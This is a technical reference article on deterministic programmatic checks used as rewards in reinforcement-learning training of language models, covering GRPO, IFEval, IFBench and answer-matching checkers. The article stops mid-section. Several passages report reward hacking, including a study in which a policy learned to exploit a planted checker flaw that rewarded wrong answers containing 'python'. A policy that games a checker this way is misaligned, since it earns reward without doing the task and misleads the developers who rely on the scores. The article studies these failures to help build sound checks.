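# Pointwise verifiable rubrics: deterministic checks as gates and reward terms in language model training

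## What a pointwise verifiable rubric is

A pointwise verifiable rubric is a set of small programs that grade one output of a language model against the requirements of one request. Developers use such rubrics mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. "Pointwise" means that each program grades an output without comparing it to another. "Verifiable" means that a program can determine whether the output meets the requirement. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced the term for one part of OpenRS, a grading system built at Alibaba.

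Suppose a town asks a model for a notice about its reopened swimming pool. The notice must be 120–150 words long, be formatted as JSON (a text format that other software can read) with a title and a body, and give the admission price as €4.50. Three programs can check these requirements. The first parses the output and confirms that both fields exist. The second splits the body at the spaces and checks that the number of pieces is within the word limits. The third searches the body for the string "€4.50". These checks take very little compute, but they don't measure whether the notice reads well or would attract visitors.

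In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, each output it samples during training is a rollout, and the number a rollout receives is its reward. Rewards can come from checks, reward models, or judges. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's preferences between outputs to give any output a score. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. One training run can use several of these sources at once.

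### From check results to a training signal

The usual algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same query, grades each one, and takes the group's average as the expectation. The advantage of rollout i is its distance from that average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

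A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Here is the calculation for four rollouts of the pool notice, with one point for each check that a rollout passes.

| Rollout | Valid JSON | 120–150 words | Contains "€4.50" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass (138 words) | pass | 3 | +1.15 |
| B | pass | fail (163 words) | pass | 2 | +0.23 |
| C | pass | pass (131 words) | fail ("4.50 euros") | 2 | +0.23 |
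| D | fail (missing brace) | fail | fail | 0 | −1.61 |

Rollout D fails all three checks because the parser cannot load its output, which leaves no body for the other two programs to check. The mean reward is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 1.09, so A's advantage is (3 − 1.75) / 1.09, or about 1.15. Training then raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in A, B and C and lowers the probability of those in D. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update for B does not identify which sentence made the notice too long.

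B and C each broke an instruction but still got a positive advantage, because D lowered the average. In a side task, Jia and colleagues trained a model to edit rubrics. They anticipated that training would reinforce "less-bad" failures like these, so they updated only on the highest-scoring rollouts.

The formula also means that only reward differences within the group affect the advantages. If D had closed its brace, all four rollouts would have passed the JSON check, which would have added the same point to every reward and left the advantages unchanged by that check. When all rewards in a group are equal, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator or setting a minimum value for it, and the group yields no update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier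 errors, lists variants that handle this part of the method differently: DAPO filters out groups whose rewards are all equal, and Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. There are also two conventions for computing the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four would lower A's advantage from 1.15 to 0.99.

### The definition and where it came from

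Jia and colleagues argue that helpfulness and creativity are easier to assess by comparing two answers, while word counts, formats and strict instructions are absolute requirements that a program can verify on a single output. They therefore derive a set of verifiers, V_q, for each query q. Each verifier c in the set takes an output o and returns a signal φ_c(o), which may be a pass or fail, an exact match or a bounded score. The signal is deterministic, meaning that the same output always gets the same result.

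For the pool notice, V_q has three members, all of them pass/fail. A request for a limerick would get a different set. The length check could also return a bounded score, say 1 inside the limits and less the further the count is outside them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use scores of this sort for transcribed text in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a Huawei system for models that read images. They warn that when the score is similarity by edit distance, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. The OpenRS definition is broader than its use in OpenRS training, where every verifier returns +1 or −1. Using those values for the four notices would change the totals to 3, 1, 1 and −3 but leave the advantages the same.

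Jia and colleagues give the set two roles. As a guardrail, a check is a hard gate, so D could lose its whole reward for the missing brace, however highly a judge rated its prose. This is meant to keep the policy away from degenerate outputs. As a reward component, a check adds its own term to the total, as in the table. The same JSON parser can serve in either role, and the policy will learn different things depending on which is chosen.

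In 2023, before the practice had its current name, the IFEval benchmark used short programs to test whether models followed instructions about length and format. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Tülu 3 training recipe introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular in January 2025 by pairing such rewards with GRPO. OpenRS added a set of checks for each query, which works alongside a judge within a single reward.

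Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the word "rubric" to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a teacher's tacit sense of quality into written criteria. They list four properties of a rubric for language models: its criteria are explicit, organised, separable into independent units, and verifiable. They call criteria "verifiable" if their design allows independent and reproducible evaluation, and they apply this standard to criteria for a judge as well. Jia and colleagues use "verifiable" more strictly, for criteria that a program can test.

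### Judge-graded rubrics, pairwise rubrics and reward models

A rubric can be pointwise without being verifiable in this strict sense. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of some 40,000 medical and scientific questions. In one version of their method a judge then decides, criterion by criterion, whether a response satisfies it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

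r = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

where each c_j is 1 or 0 and w_j is its weight. Gunjal and colleagues observe that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, weight 1, and a program that compares the answer with the known one. A pointwise verifiable rubric fits the same formula with any number of criteria, provided that a program computes each c_j. The arithmetic is identical, and the difference lies in where the ones and zeros come from. As *ExecRubrics* (2026) puts the problem, whether an output satisfies a criterion in descriptive natural language is "not directly computable". "The notice sounds welcoming" has to go to a judge.

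Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties in both kinds of pointwise rubric. *Rubric-Arrow* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for judges and replaces each verdict with a margin, the probability that the judge assigns to "true" minus the probability that it assigns to "false". A pass/fail program doesn't produce these probabilities, so it can't use this method. Three equally weighted checks can produce only four different totals, and notices B and C tied although they went wrong in different ways.

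A pairwise rubric grades an output by comparing it with another. In OpenRS, a judge lists the differences in meaning between two outputs, writes weighted criteria suited to those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2 according to which output does better. Because the score depends on both outputs, the same notice can score well against a weak rival and badly against a strong one, while its word count is 138 whatever it is compared with. Pairwise grading also takes more computation. Comparing every rollout with every other in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons. OpenRS instead picks one rollout at random as an anchor and compares the other seven with it, in both orders because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

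GRPO also compares rollouts, but only after grading, when it computes each rollout's advantage from the group's scores. The check is still pointwise because it grades each rollout on its own.

A reward model is also pointwise, because it scores one output at a time, although developers typically train it on pairs, fitting the score so that the preferred output of each pair comes out higher. Unlike a check, it has no stated criterion. Jia and colleagues object that it compresses many dimensions of preference into one opaque number, from which nobody can recover the reason for a low score. With a check, a developer who wants to know why notice C lost a point can read the line of code that looked for "€4.50".

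### Where the boundary runs

The definition requires checks to be deterministic, but a language model judge can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each next token, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave four judges identical comparisons ten times each, at temperature zero, on Google's cloud platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini from 13.3% to 2.8%, but that of GPT-4.1-mini only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The suspected cause is rounding that varies with the other requests a server is processing at the same time, though neither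 paper isolates it.

This variation comes from how the model is served, and engineers can remove it. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) describes two ways to do so for programs that call a language model. One is to host an open model locally and control its sources of variation, and the other is to store the model's responses and reuse them. A judge run either way would meet the OpenRS definition as worded, but it still seems right to exclude it. Its criterion is a sentence in a prompt, and how that sentence is interpreted depends on the model's weights, so nobody can work out beforehand which outputs will pass.

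Some systems combine a model with a program. Yu and colleagues use a language model to extract a value from the response, such as a time or an option letter, and code to compare that value with the target. They hide the target from the model so that the model cannot copy it. They also forbid having the model return "true" for a complicated description and using code to confirm the word, because the code must check a value from the response, not the model's judgment. The comparison is deterministic, but the result can still vary if the model extracts different values from the same response.

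It is harder to decide whether a language-identification classifier counts as a check. This is a small trained model that takes a text and returns a label such as "French". A developer might want one because policies sometimes switch language midway through an answer, a violation for which Yu and colleagues set the entire reward to zero. With fixed weights, the classifier should return the same label for the same text every time. But its rule was learned from data, as a reward model's is, and a frozen reward model is just as repeatable. The best argument for counting the classifier as a check is that a text's language is not a matter of taste, so the developer can measure the classifier's error rate on texts of known language before training begins. This separates it from a reward model only by degree, and OpenRS also lists agreement with the user's language among the principles that guide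 its judge.

Unit tests run a piece of code on a set of inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a test draws its inputs at random, the same rollout could earn the reward on one run and lose it on the next. For example, a function that is wrong on one input in a hundred will pass a test of twenty random inputs about 82% of the time. Fixing the seed of the random number generator prevents this by making the seed a parameter of the check, so the twenty inputs are the same on every run. But if none of those inputs exposes the fault, the faulty function will always pass.

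### Deterministic does not mean valid

A deterministic check returns the same result every time it runs on the same input, but that result can still be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) includes an experimental verifier that deliberately corrupts its own input with random flips, using a fixed seed so that the same flips recur. To find out whether a check is valid, the developer has to compare its results with evidence from outside the program.

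Notice C lost a point for writing "4.50 euros", although the price was right. Gupta and Joshi cite the same failure in mathematics, where a program that compares strings treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. One audit in their survey found a checker that always accepts answers off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

How much such errors matter depends on their pattern. Gupta and Joshi write ρ+ for the probability that a verifier passes an output that should fail, and ρ− for the probability that it fails one that should pass. If the errors fall at random within each class, the average difference in reward between good and bad outputs shrinks from 1 to

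J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

One rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and accepted no wrong ones. Its J is about 0.90, so under this model the policy should learn the same thing as it would with an error-free checker, only slightly more slowly.

The repeatability of a deterministic check makes it a clean training signal, but also makes its mistakes easy to learn. The check errs on the same outputs each time rather than at random, those outputs tend to have something in common, and GRPO raises the probability of whatever the check accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled experiments on arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues, who planted a flaw that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". By the end of training, the policy solved 0.6% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When a planted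 flaw gave the reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

A program that always applies its criterion correctly can still reward the wrong thing if the criterion is too weak. For the pool notice, a body that reads "Admission no longer costs €4.50" contains the required string, and 130 words of repeated slogans satisfy the length limits. Gupta and Joshi distinguish this specification error from verifier error because a more accurate verifier corrects only verifier error. Better string matching would pass C, but it would still pass the slogans too.

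## Checks on length, format and wording

When a prompt asks for 120–150 words, whoever writes the check has to decide what counts as a word. Checks on length, format and wording involve many small decisions like this, and each one affects which rollouts earn the reward.

### From an instruction to a function

The usual way of writing these checks goes back to IFEval. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) defined 25 templates, such as "Answer with at least / around / at most {N} words". Filling in the blanks produces a sentence for the prompt, and a program receives the same values as parameters. The code published by Google Research stores each prompt with a list of instruction names and a matching list of parameters. The program therefore does not need to interpret the sentence, and a developer can reword the prompt without changing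 the check.

For the pool notice, the two word limits are two uses of one template:

```
template:    Answer with {relation} {N} words.
parameters:  relation = "at least",   N = 120
             relation = "less than",  N = 151

word_count_check(text, relation, N):
    words = split_into_words(text)       # parsing
    n = length(words)
    if relation == "at least":           # comparison
        return n >= N                    # result: pass or fail
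    if relation == "less than":
        return n < N
```

Little can go wrong in the comparison except confusing "less than" with "at most". Google Research tests for this with a 16-word sentence, which has to fail "less than 16" and pass "at least 16". Competent programmers are more likely to disagree about how to split the text into words.

### Two ways to count words

A word counter can count the pieces of text between spaces, as a textbook function on a Whitman College course page does by looking for each change from text to white space. It can also count unbroken runs of letters and digits, and IFEval's counter gives totals consistent with that rule. A test in Google Research's *instructions_util_test.py* requires a count of six for the sentence "Hyphenated-word has two word counts.", whereas splitting at the spaces gives five.

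| Text | Pieces between spaces | Runs of letters and digits |
|---|---|---|
| Hyphenated-word has two word counts. | 5 | 6 |
| Adults pay €4.50. | 3 | 4 |
| * Bring a towel | 4 | 3 |
| We're open – come in! | 5 | 5 |
| 游泳池重新开放，门票4.50欧元。 | 1 | 3 |

In the third row, splitting at spaces counts the markdown bullet as a word. Both methods count five words in the fourth row, where most people would count four. Splitting at spaces counts the dash as a word, and the other method counts "We're" as two.

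The Chinese sentence ("The pool is reopening, admission 4.50 euros") has no spaces, so the white-space counter treats it as one word. A whole page of such text would also count as one word, so it would pass almost any upper limit and fail any useful minimum. The documentation of textmetrics, a library for text statistics, describes the same behaviour for unspaced Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Counting runs of letters gives three only because the text breaks at the comma and the decimal point. Neither count is useful, so a developer who trains on Chinese prompts needs another template, probably one that counts characters.

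In English the difference matters mainly near a limit. Suppose a pool notice has 148 strings separated by spaces, including three hyphenated compounds and the price. The white-space counter passes it, while the letter-run counter counts 152 words and fails it. Neither program has a bug, but the policy learns from whichever one supplies the reward. Near the upper limit, the letter-run counter rewards the policy for avoiding hyphens.

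Sentences are harder to count than words. An exercise on the Whitman College page defines a sentence as anything that ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Google Research's tests include a text that mentions "The U.S.A", "Ph.D. students" and "a .com website". The expected count is two sentences, but a program that counted those three punctuation marks would find seven.

### Text around the JSON

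A format check hands the parsing to an existing program and then inspects what comes back. For the pool notice it could look like this:

```
json_check(output, required_fields):
    data = parse_json(output)
    if parsing failed:            return FAIL
    if data is not an object:     return FAIL
    for field in required_fields:
        if field not in data:     return FAIL
        if data[field] is empty:  return FAIL
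    return PASS
```

The second test is needed because a bare string is valid JSON, so a single sentence in quotation marks would otherwise pass. Without the last test, a response with an empty title and an empty body would also pass.

This version fails any output that opens with "Here is the notice:", even if valid JSON follows. Another programmer might parse only the text from the first opening brace to the last closing brace. That version passes the same output, as well as JSON inside a code fence, the lines of three backticks that models often put around code.

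The right version depends on where the output goes. If other software loads it directly, a preamble causes an error. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, supplies a formatting prompt that rules out code fences and any text before or after the JSON. A person reading the output in a chat window can skip the preamble.

Leniency about the contents is riskier. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested checks on tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to operate other software. A lax check confirmed that the required keys were present but did not properly check the rest. Each of ten runs gave it 500 incorrect calls, with faults such as wrong tool names, wrong values, duplicate keys and extra fields. It passed 86.9% of them on average, while a strict check passed none. The calls were test cases aimed at such gaps, so the figure indicates how much room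 a policy would have to earn the reward with a wrong call, not how often the check would wrongly pass ordinary outputs.

### IFEval and its two scores

IFEval's 25 templates fall into nine groups. They cover keywords, language, length, content such as a postscript, format, capital letters, punctuation, how the response starts and ends, and combinations such as repeating the request before answering it. Google Research's test files show how its programmers settled awkward cases. A ban on the word "GENE" applies regardless of capitalization but only to whole words, so "generation" is allowed. A title in double angle brackets may come at the end of the text, but it can't be blank. When the instruction is to answer with one of several given options, "My answer is no" passes even with two more sentences after it. When the instruction is to give two different responses, they pass even if they differ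 by only one digit.

Zhou and colleagues made the prompts by appending one to three random instructions to a base request. Some combinations made no sense, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they had a language model identify illogical prompts and removed those. They then had a model rephrase the rest for variety, and checked and edited every prompt by hand. The final set had 541 prompts.

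They report instruction-level accuracy, the share of individual instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. A response that follows two of its three instructions adds two successes to the first measure and none to the second. In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions and followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts.

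Both figures come from strict scoring, which runs the check on the output as it stands. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this produced false negatives. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold, the markdown asterisks defeat a plain string match. They added a loose score, which passes an output if any of eight versions of it passes the strict check:

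loose(o) = max over t of strict(T_t(o)),  t = 1, …, 8

The eight versions come from three yes-or-no choices, which are to delete the asterisks, the first line and the last line. Deleting lines is meant to excuse openings such as "Sure, here it is:" and closings such as "Hope it helps." A preamble before correct JSON is the example that *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives of an output that fails strict scoring and passes loose scoring. But the outcome depends on where the line breaks fall. This is how the parser above would treat five outputs under each kind of scoring, with the brace search for comparison:

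| Output | Strict | Loose | Brace search |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON alone | pass | pass | pass |
| Preamble on its own line, then JSON | fail | pass | pass |
| Preamble and JSON on the same line | fail | fail | pass |
| JSON in a code fence | fail | pass | pass |
| Preamble, then JSON in a code fence | fail | fail | pass |

Loose scoring fails the last output because it would have to delete two lines at the top and can delete only one.

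Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can also pass outputs that broke the instruction, and they give word counts as the example. Deleting text can only lower a count, so a notice that is too long may pass, but one that is too short still fails. A notice that is 20 words too long passes if deleting its first line removes at least 20 words, and a response with a forbidden comma passes if the comma is in the first line. In its code, Google Research describes the loose score as an upper bound. At prompt level, the loose score was 79.3% for GPT-4 and 47.0% for Google's PaLM 2 Small, compared with strict scores of 76.9% and 43.1%.

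A benchmark can report both strict and loose scores, but a reward has to use one of them. The loose score would not penalize a policy for keeping its preamble, but under the strict score the policy would lose the reward over a pair of asterisks that no user minds.

### How often the checks are wrong

Developers can usually estimate error rates by comparing a sample of automatic verdicts with human ones. *CAPITU* (2026), an instruction-following benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, describes an audit of 100 automatic verdicts in which people overturned none of the 53 passes and 8 of the 47 fails. In Gupta and Joshi's terms, the checks failed 8 of 61 correct outputs (ρ− = 0.13) and passed none of 39 incorrect ones (ρ+ = 0), which gives J = 0.87. However, with only 39 incorrect outputs in the sample, the true ρ+ could be as high as about 7%.

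The eight errors came from three functions. One of them counted connectives by looking them up in an incomplete list. Another defined a bullet list differently from its prompt. Elsewhere in the same benchmark, a check that required "Observando" as the first word failed a response because it began with "#", the Markdown sign for a heading. *CAPITU* estimates that repairing the functions would add only one or two points to most models' scores. The same faults could do more harm in training, because connectives missing from the list would never be rewarded.

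*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 checks with labels that people assigned without seeing the program's verdict, using 15 to 31 outputs for each check. After one check was repaired, eighteen agreed with the labels every time. The other, which required at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of fifteen outputs. The repaired check had counted the opening line of a code fence as a short title, so it passed outputs that should have failed. This error was found only because people had labelled the outputs independently.

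Language models can also write the checks. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write Python code for every length, format and keyword constraint in a training set of 22,000 instructions. They read through the scripts and found almost no errors. They also ran a pilot experiment on pairs of responses in which the worse one broke only constraints of these types. Automatically generated code identified the better response in 60.6% of pairs, whereas faultless checks should come close to 100%. Ties may account for some of the shortfall, but a script can look correct and still produce wrong results on real outputs.

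Code was still much better than a judge at this task. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, picked the better response in 31.5% of the same pairs. It did worst on keywords and length, which Peng and colleagues attribute to difficulty with counting.

### IFBench

By mid-2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 templates. At the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), they built IFBench, which tests the same skill with 58 new constraints, or checkable conditions attached to a request. At the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

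Pyatkin and colleagues collected ideas for constraints from users of language models, wrote others to cover basic skills, and kept those for which they could easily write a Python check. The constraints fall into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Use at least N different coordinating conjunctions |
| Ratio | Keep two statements for every question |
| Words | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
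| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Format | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Copy | Repeat the request with its first word changed |
| Custom | Count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7 |

The benchmark has 300 prompts. Except in the custom category, which supplies its own tasks, the prompts add constraints to real user requests held out from a public collection of chat logs. Human annotators confirmed that each constraint suited its request. In a multi-turn version of the benchmark, the model receives a finished answer and has to rewrite it to meet the constraint.

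Some of these checks rely on more fragile parsing than IFEval's. One constraint requires a keyword to be the m-th word of the n-th sentence, so if the sentence splitter wrongly ends a sentence at "Ph.D." early in the text, the check will look for the keyword in the wrong place. Another requires the response to start with a verb. A program needs a word list or a grammatical tagger to test this, and a word like "Light" could be a verb or a noun. A third requires words to alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables. A syllable counter must estimate from spelling or look words up, and the one in textmetrics returns 1 for any non-English word.

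For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints with their checks, a set they call IFTrain. Most require a single operation, such as copying a span of the input, counting a letter or starting every sentence with a given word. To combine constraints in one prompt, they keep a dictionary of which constraints contradict each other. A script checks the dictionary before adding a constraint, so no prompt would require both all capitals and all lower case.

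Zhou and colleagues reviewed their 541 prompts by hand. Screening with a dictionary of conflicting constraints is faster for tens of thousands of prompts, but it probably misses some conflicts. For example, asking for five paragraphs is reasonable with a 500-word limit and absurd with a 20-word limit. A dictionary that lists only types of constraint has to ban that pair altogether or allow the absurd version. If an impossible pair gets through, the policy can't earn full reward on that prompt whatever it writes.

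### Training on the checks

Tülu 3, the training recipe that introduced the term RLVR, already included an RLVR stage on IFEval-style constraints. It followed a stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, the model scored 81.1 on IFEval after DPO and 82.4 after RLVR. Peng and colleagues call that improvement limited.

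Pyatkin and colleagues started again from the DPO version of the model, Tülu-3-8B-DPO, with a recipe they call IF-RLVR. They took instructions from Tülu 3's training data, appended constraints from IFEval and IFTrain, and usually ended up with 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The policy produced 16 rollouts for each prompt and learned from them through GRPO. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs. The reward for a prompt with n constraints is a weighted sum:

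R = v_1·m_1·w_1 + … + v_n·m_n·w_n

where v_i is the result of check i, and m_i and w_i are a multiplier and a weight for that constraint. If every multiplier and weight is 1, the reward is the number of constraints met.

The summed reward is larger for prompts with more constraints, but the advantage formula cancels that difference, so dividing by the number of constraints would change nothing. Partial credit matters more than this scaling. If every rollout in a group misses at least one of five constraints, rewarding only perfect outputs would give them all zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. With a sum, a rollout that meets four constraints scores higher than one that meets two.

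On IFEval the model rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and on IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6. The gains by category were uneven:

| Category | Before | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval: format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| IFEval: capital letters | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| IFEval: keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFEval: length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench: count | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench: format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench: sentence | 13.3 | 36.7 |
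| IFBench: words | 7.0 | 48.1 |

Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests changed by about two points or less, but a judge rated answers to ordinary requests lower.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) replicated the original experiment with newer models. They ran IF-RLVR on the 95,373 training prompts released with IFBench, each with one to five constraints. They trained Tülu-3-8B-DPO and two Qwen3 models, with each Qwen3 model trained both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench across the five settings rose from 27.0 to 44.9. Word-level constraints improved the most, as in the original experiment.

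Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for why reinforcement learning works here. Before training, their two models' chance of satisfying an IFEval prompt at least once in 64 attempts was over 20 points higher than their chance in a single attempt. The models already had the ability but used it unreliably. GRPO can improve such models because their groups of sampled responses contain both successes and failures.

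### Which parts of the recipe matter

Pyatkin and colleagues varied one part of the training setup at a time. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. This may be because harder prompts leave more rollouts with room to improve.

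They also changed the values that fill the blanks. In one run, the limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. Policies trained on such separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than policies trained on the test range. Policies trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better. So the policy seems to learn something about the values as well as the rule, and a developer can easily address this by sampling values from a wide range.

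Another set of runs left out one IFEval category at a time. Omitting length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score the most. Omitting format or capital-letter constraints barely changed the score, which stayed at about 89.7. The policy had already scored 94.2 on format and 82.9 on capital letters before any of this training, so it had much less to gain from training on them. The small change therefore may not show that skill at length and keywords carries over to format.

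The same checks can also select data for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled answers from five other models, paired an answer that met every constraint with one that broke at least one, and got 31,751 pairs. They then trained with DPO and with GRPO on the same prompts. All the scores are strict:

| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
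| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage before DPO, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. GRPO scores nine or ten points higher on IFEval. On IFBench, starting from the DPO model, it scores 1.3 points higher, a difference of about four prompts out of 300 that could easily be chance. The comparison is therefore strong evidence for GRPO on the constraints in the training set, but only weak evidence on new ones.

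GRPO's advantage may come partly from the pairs used for DPO. DPO needs an answer that meets every constraint, and the five models rarely produced one for a difficult prompt. Llama-3.1-405B produced one for 21% of prompts and Llama3-8B for 6%. Prompts with a single constraint accounted for 54% of the fully correct answers, and prompts with five accounted for only 2%. The DPO data was therefore skewed toward easy prompts, while GRPO could learn from partial success on hard ones.

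### Transfer to constraints outside the training set

The rise on IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6 is the main evidence that the skill transfers, since none of its checks supplied rewards during training. However, some of these "unseen" constraints closely resemble ones in IFTrain. Both lists have a constraint, in nearly identical words, that puts a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. IFTrain also requires a palindrome where IFBench requires ten, and forbids any repeated word where IFBench limits how often a word may repeat. All three IFBench constraints are in the "words" category, which rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Scores by category don't separate constraints that resemble training ones from the rest, so the transfer to unfamiliar constraints could be smaller than the overall rise suggests.

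Experiments on the mix of training constraints support the same conclusion. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. As expected, the IFEval score was highest with all 25. The IFBench score depended much less on the number of IFEval constraints.

Starting from a model without any instruction training gave better transfer to IFBench. After IF-RLVR, the base Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 92.2 and 44.6 for Tülu-3-8B-DPO, which was built from the same base model. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning that the base models wrote before answering. This is plausible, because written reasoning lets a model plan or count first. But the base models also had a limit of 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048 and no penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the experiment didn't separate these factors.

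Results on the multi-turn version of IFBench, where the model has to revise an existing answer, depended on the starting model. After training only on single-turn prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on the single-turn version and 71.7 on the multi-turn version, while the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8 and 50.0. Training the Instruct model on a mixture of single-turn and multi-turn prompts raised its scores to 54.8 and 72.9.

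IFBench has since become a standard test. Ai2 (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, added it to its Intelligence Index in 2025. *STAIF* (2026), a July 2026 paper on another training method for instruction following, reports prompt-level scores of 38.7 strict and 43.8 loose for GPT-4.1, and 39.7 and 43.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with the *STAIF* method averaged 52.7 across strict and loose scores at both levels, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 46.4. A small model with targeted training could therefore beat much larger models from 2025 on this benchmark. Yoon and colleagues found that constraint satisfaction varied widely among the newer frontier models they tested, and that the models with higher scores tended to give poorer answers.

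Scores from different sources may not be comparable, because strict and loose results for the same model can differ by five points. Ai2 notes that the IFBench scores in its paper are generally loose and come from a single answer per prompt at temperature zero. Liquid AI, a model developer, also uses loose scoring but averages five answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

The gains transfer less well beyond programmatic checks. Yoon and colleagues tested their trained policies on three benchmarks whose criteria also cover qualities such as meaning and usefulness. Across five model settings and nine measures, IF-RLVR improved on the starting model in 14 of 45 comparisons. Four of the 14 improvements were on a measure of formatting, the one closest to the training constraints. Six came from one setting, Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning got worse on all nine measures.

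## Exact match and other checks against a known answer

A correctness check compares the answer in a rollout with a reference answer stored with the prompt, whereas the checks described so far mostly test an output's form.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy reward is a well-known example. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known result. For programming problems, the reward came from running the submitted code on prepared test cases. A separate reward covered format. Gupta and Joshi note that many researchers assumed such rewards would be difficult to game. Apart from gaming, later studies have found that the programs often grade honest answers incorrectly.

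### Extract, normalise, compare

A correctness check extracts the final answer from the response, normalises that answer and the reference into a common form, and compares the two.

Extraction usually depends on a marker that the prompt requires, such as LaTeX's \boxed{}. A response that solves the problem but omits the box fails. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. A language model can extract answers from looser wording, as in the Huawei system, but it may supply an answer that the response never gave. Yu and colleagues tested their extractor on 250 responses that discussed a problem without settling on a final answer. Of the program-checked criteria that should have failed, 10.5% passed. The figure rose to 15.9% when the extractor was also given the target and the image.

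Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, such as spaces or two LaTeX commands for the same fraction. The comparison can then take one of four forms:

| Comparison | Accepts the answer if | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| String | the characters are identical | rejects "2/1" for "2:1" |
| Number | the values agree within a tolerance | accepts a near miss |
| Symbolic | algebra shows the expressions to be equal | rejects an equal form that its rules don't cover |
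| Unit tests | the code returns the expected outputs | accepts code that fails on untested inputs |

Suppose the question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the reference answer is "1/2". Here are the verdicts of four simple checkers. The last three read fractions and decimals as numbers and differ only in how they treat a percent sign.

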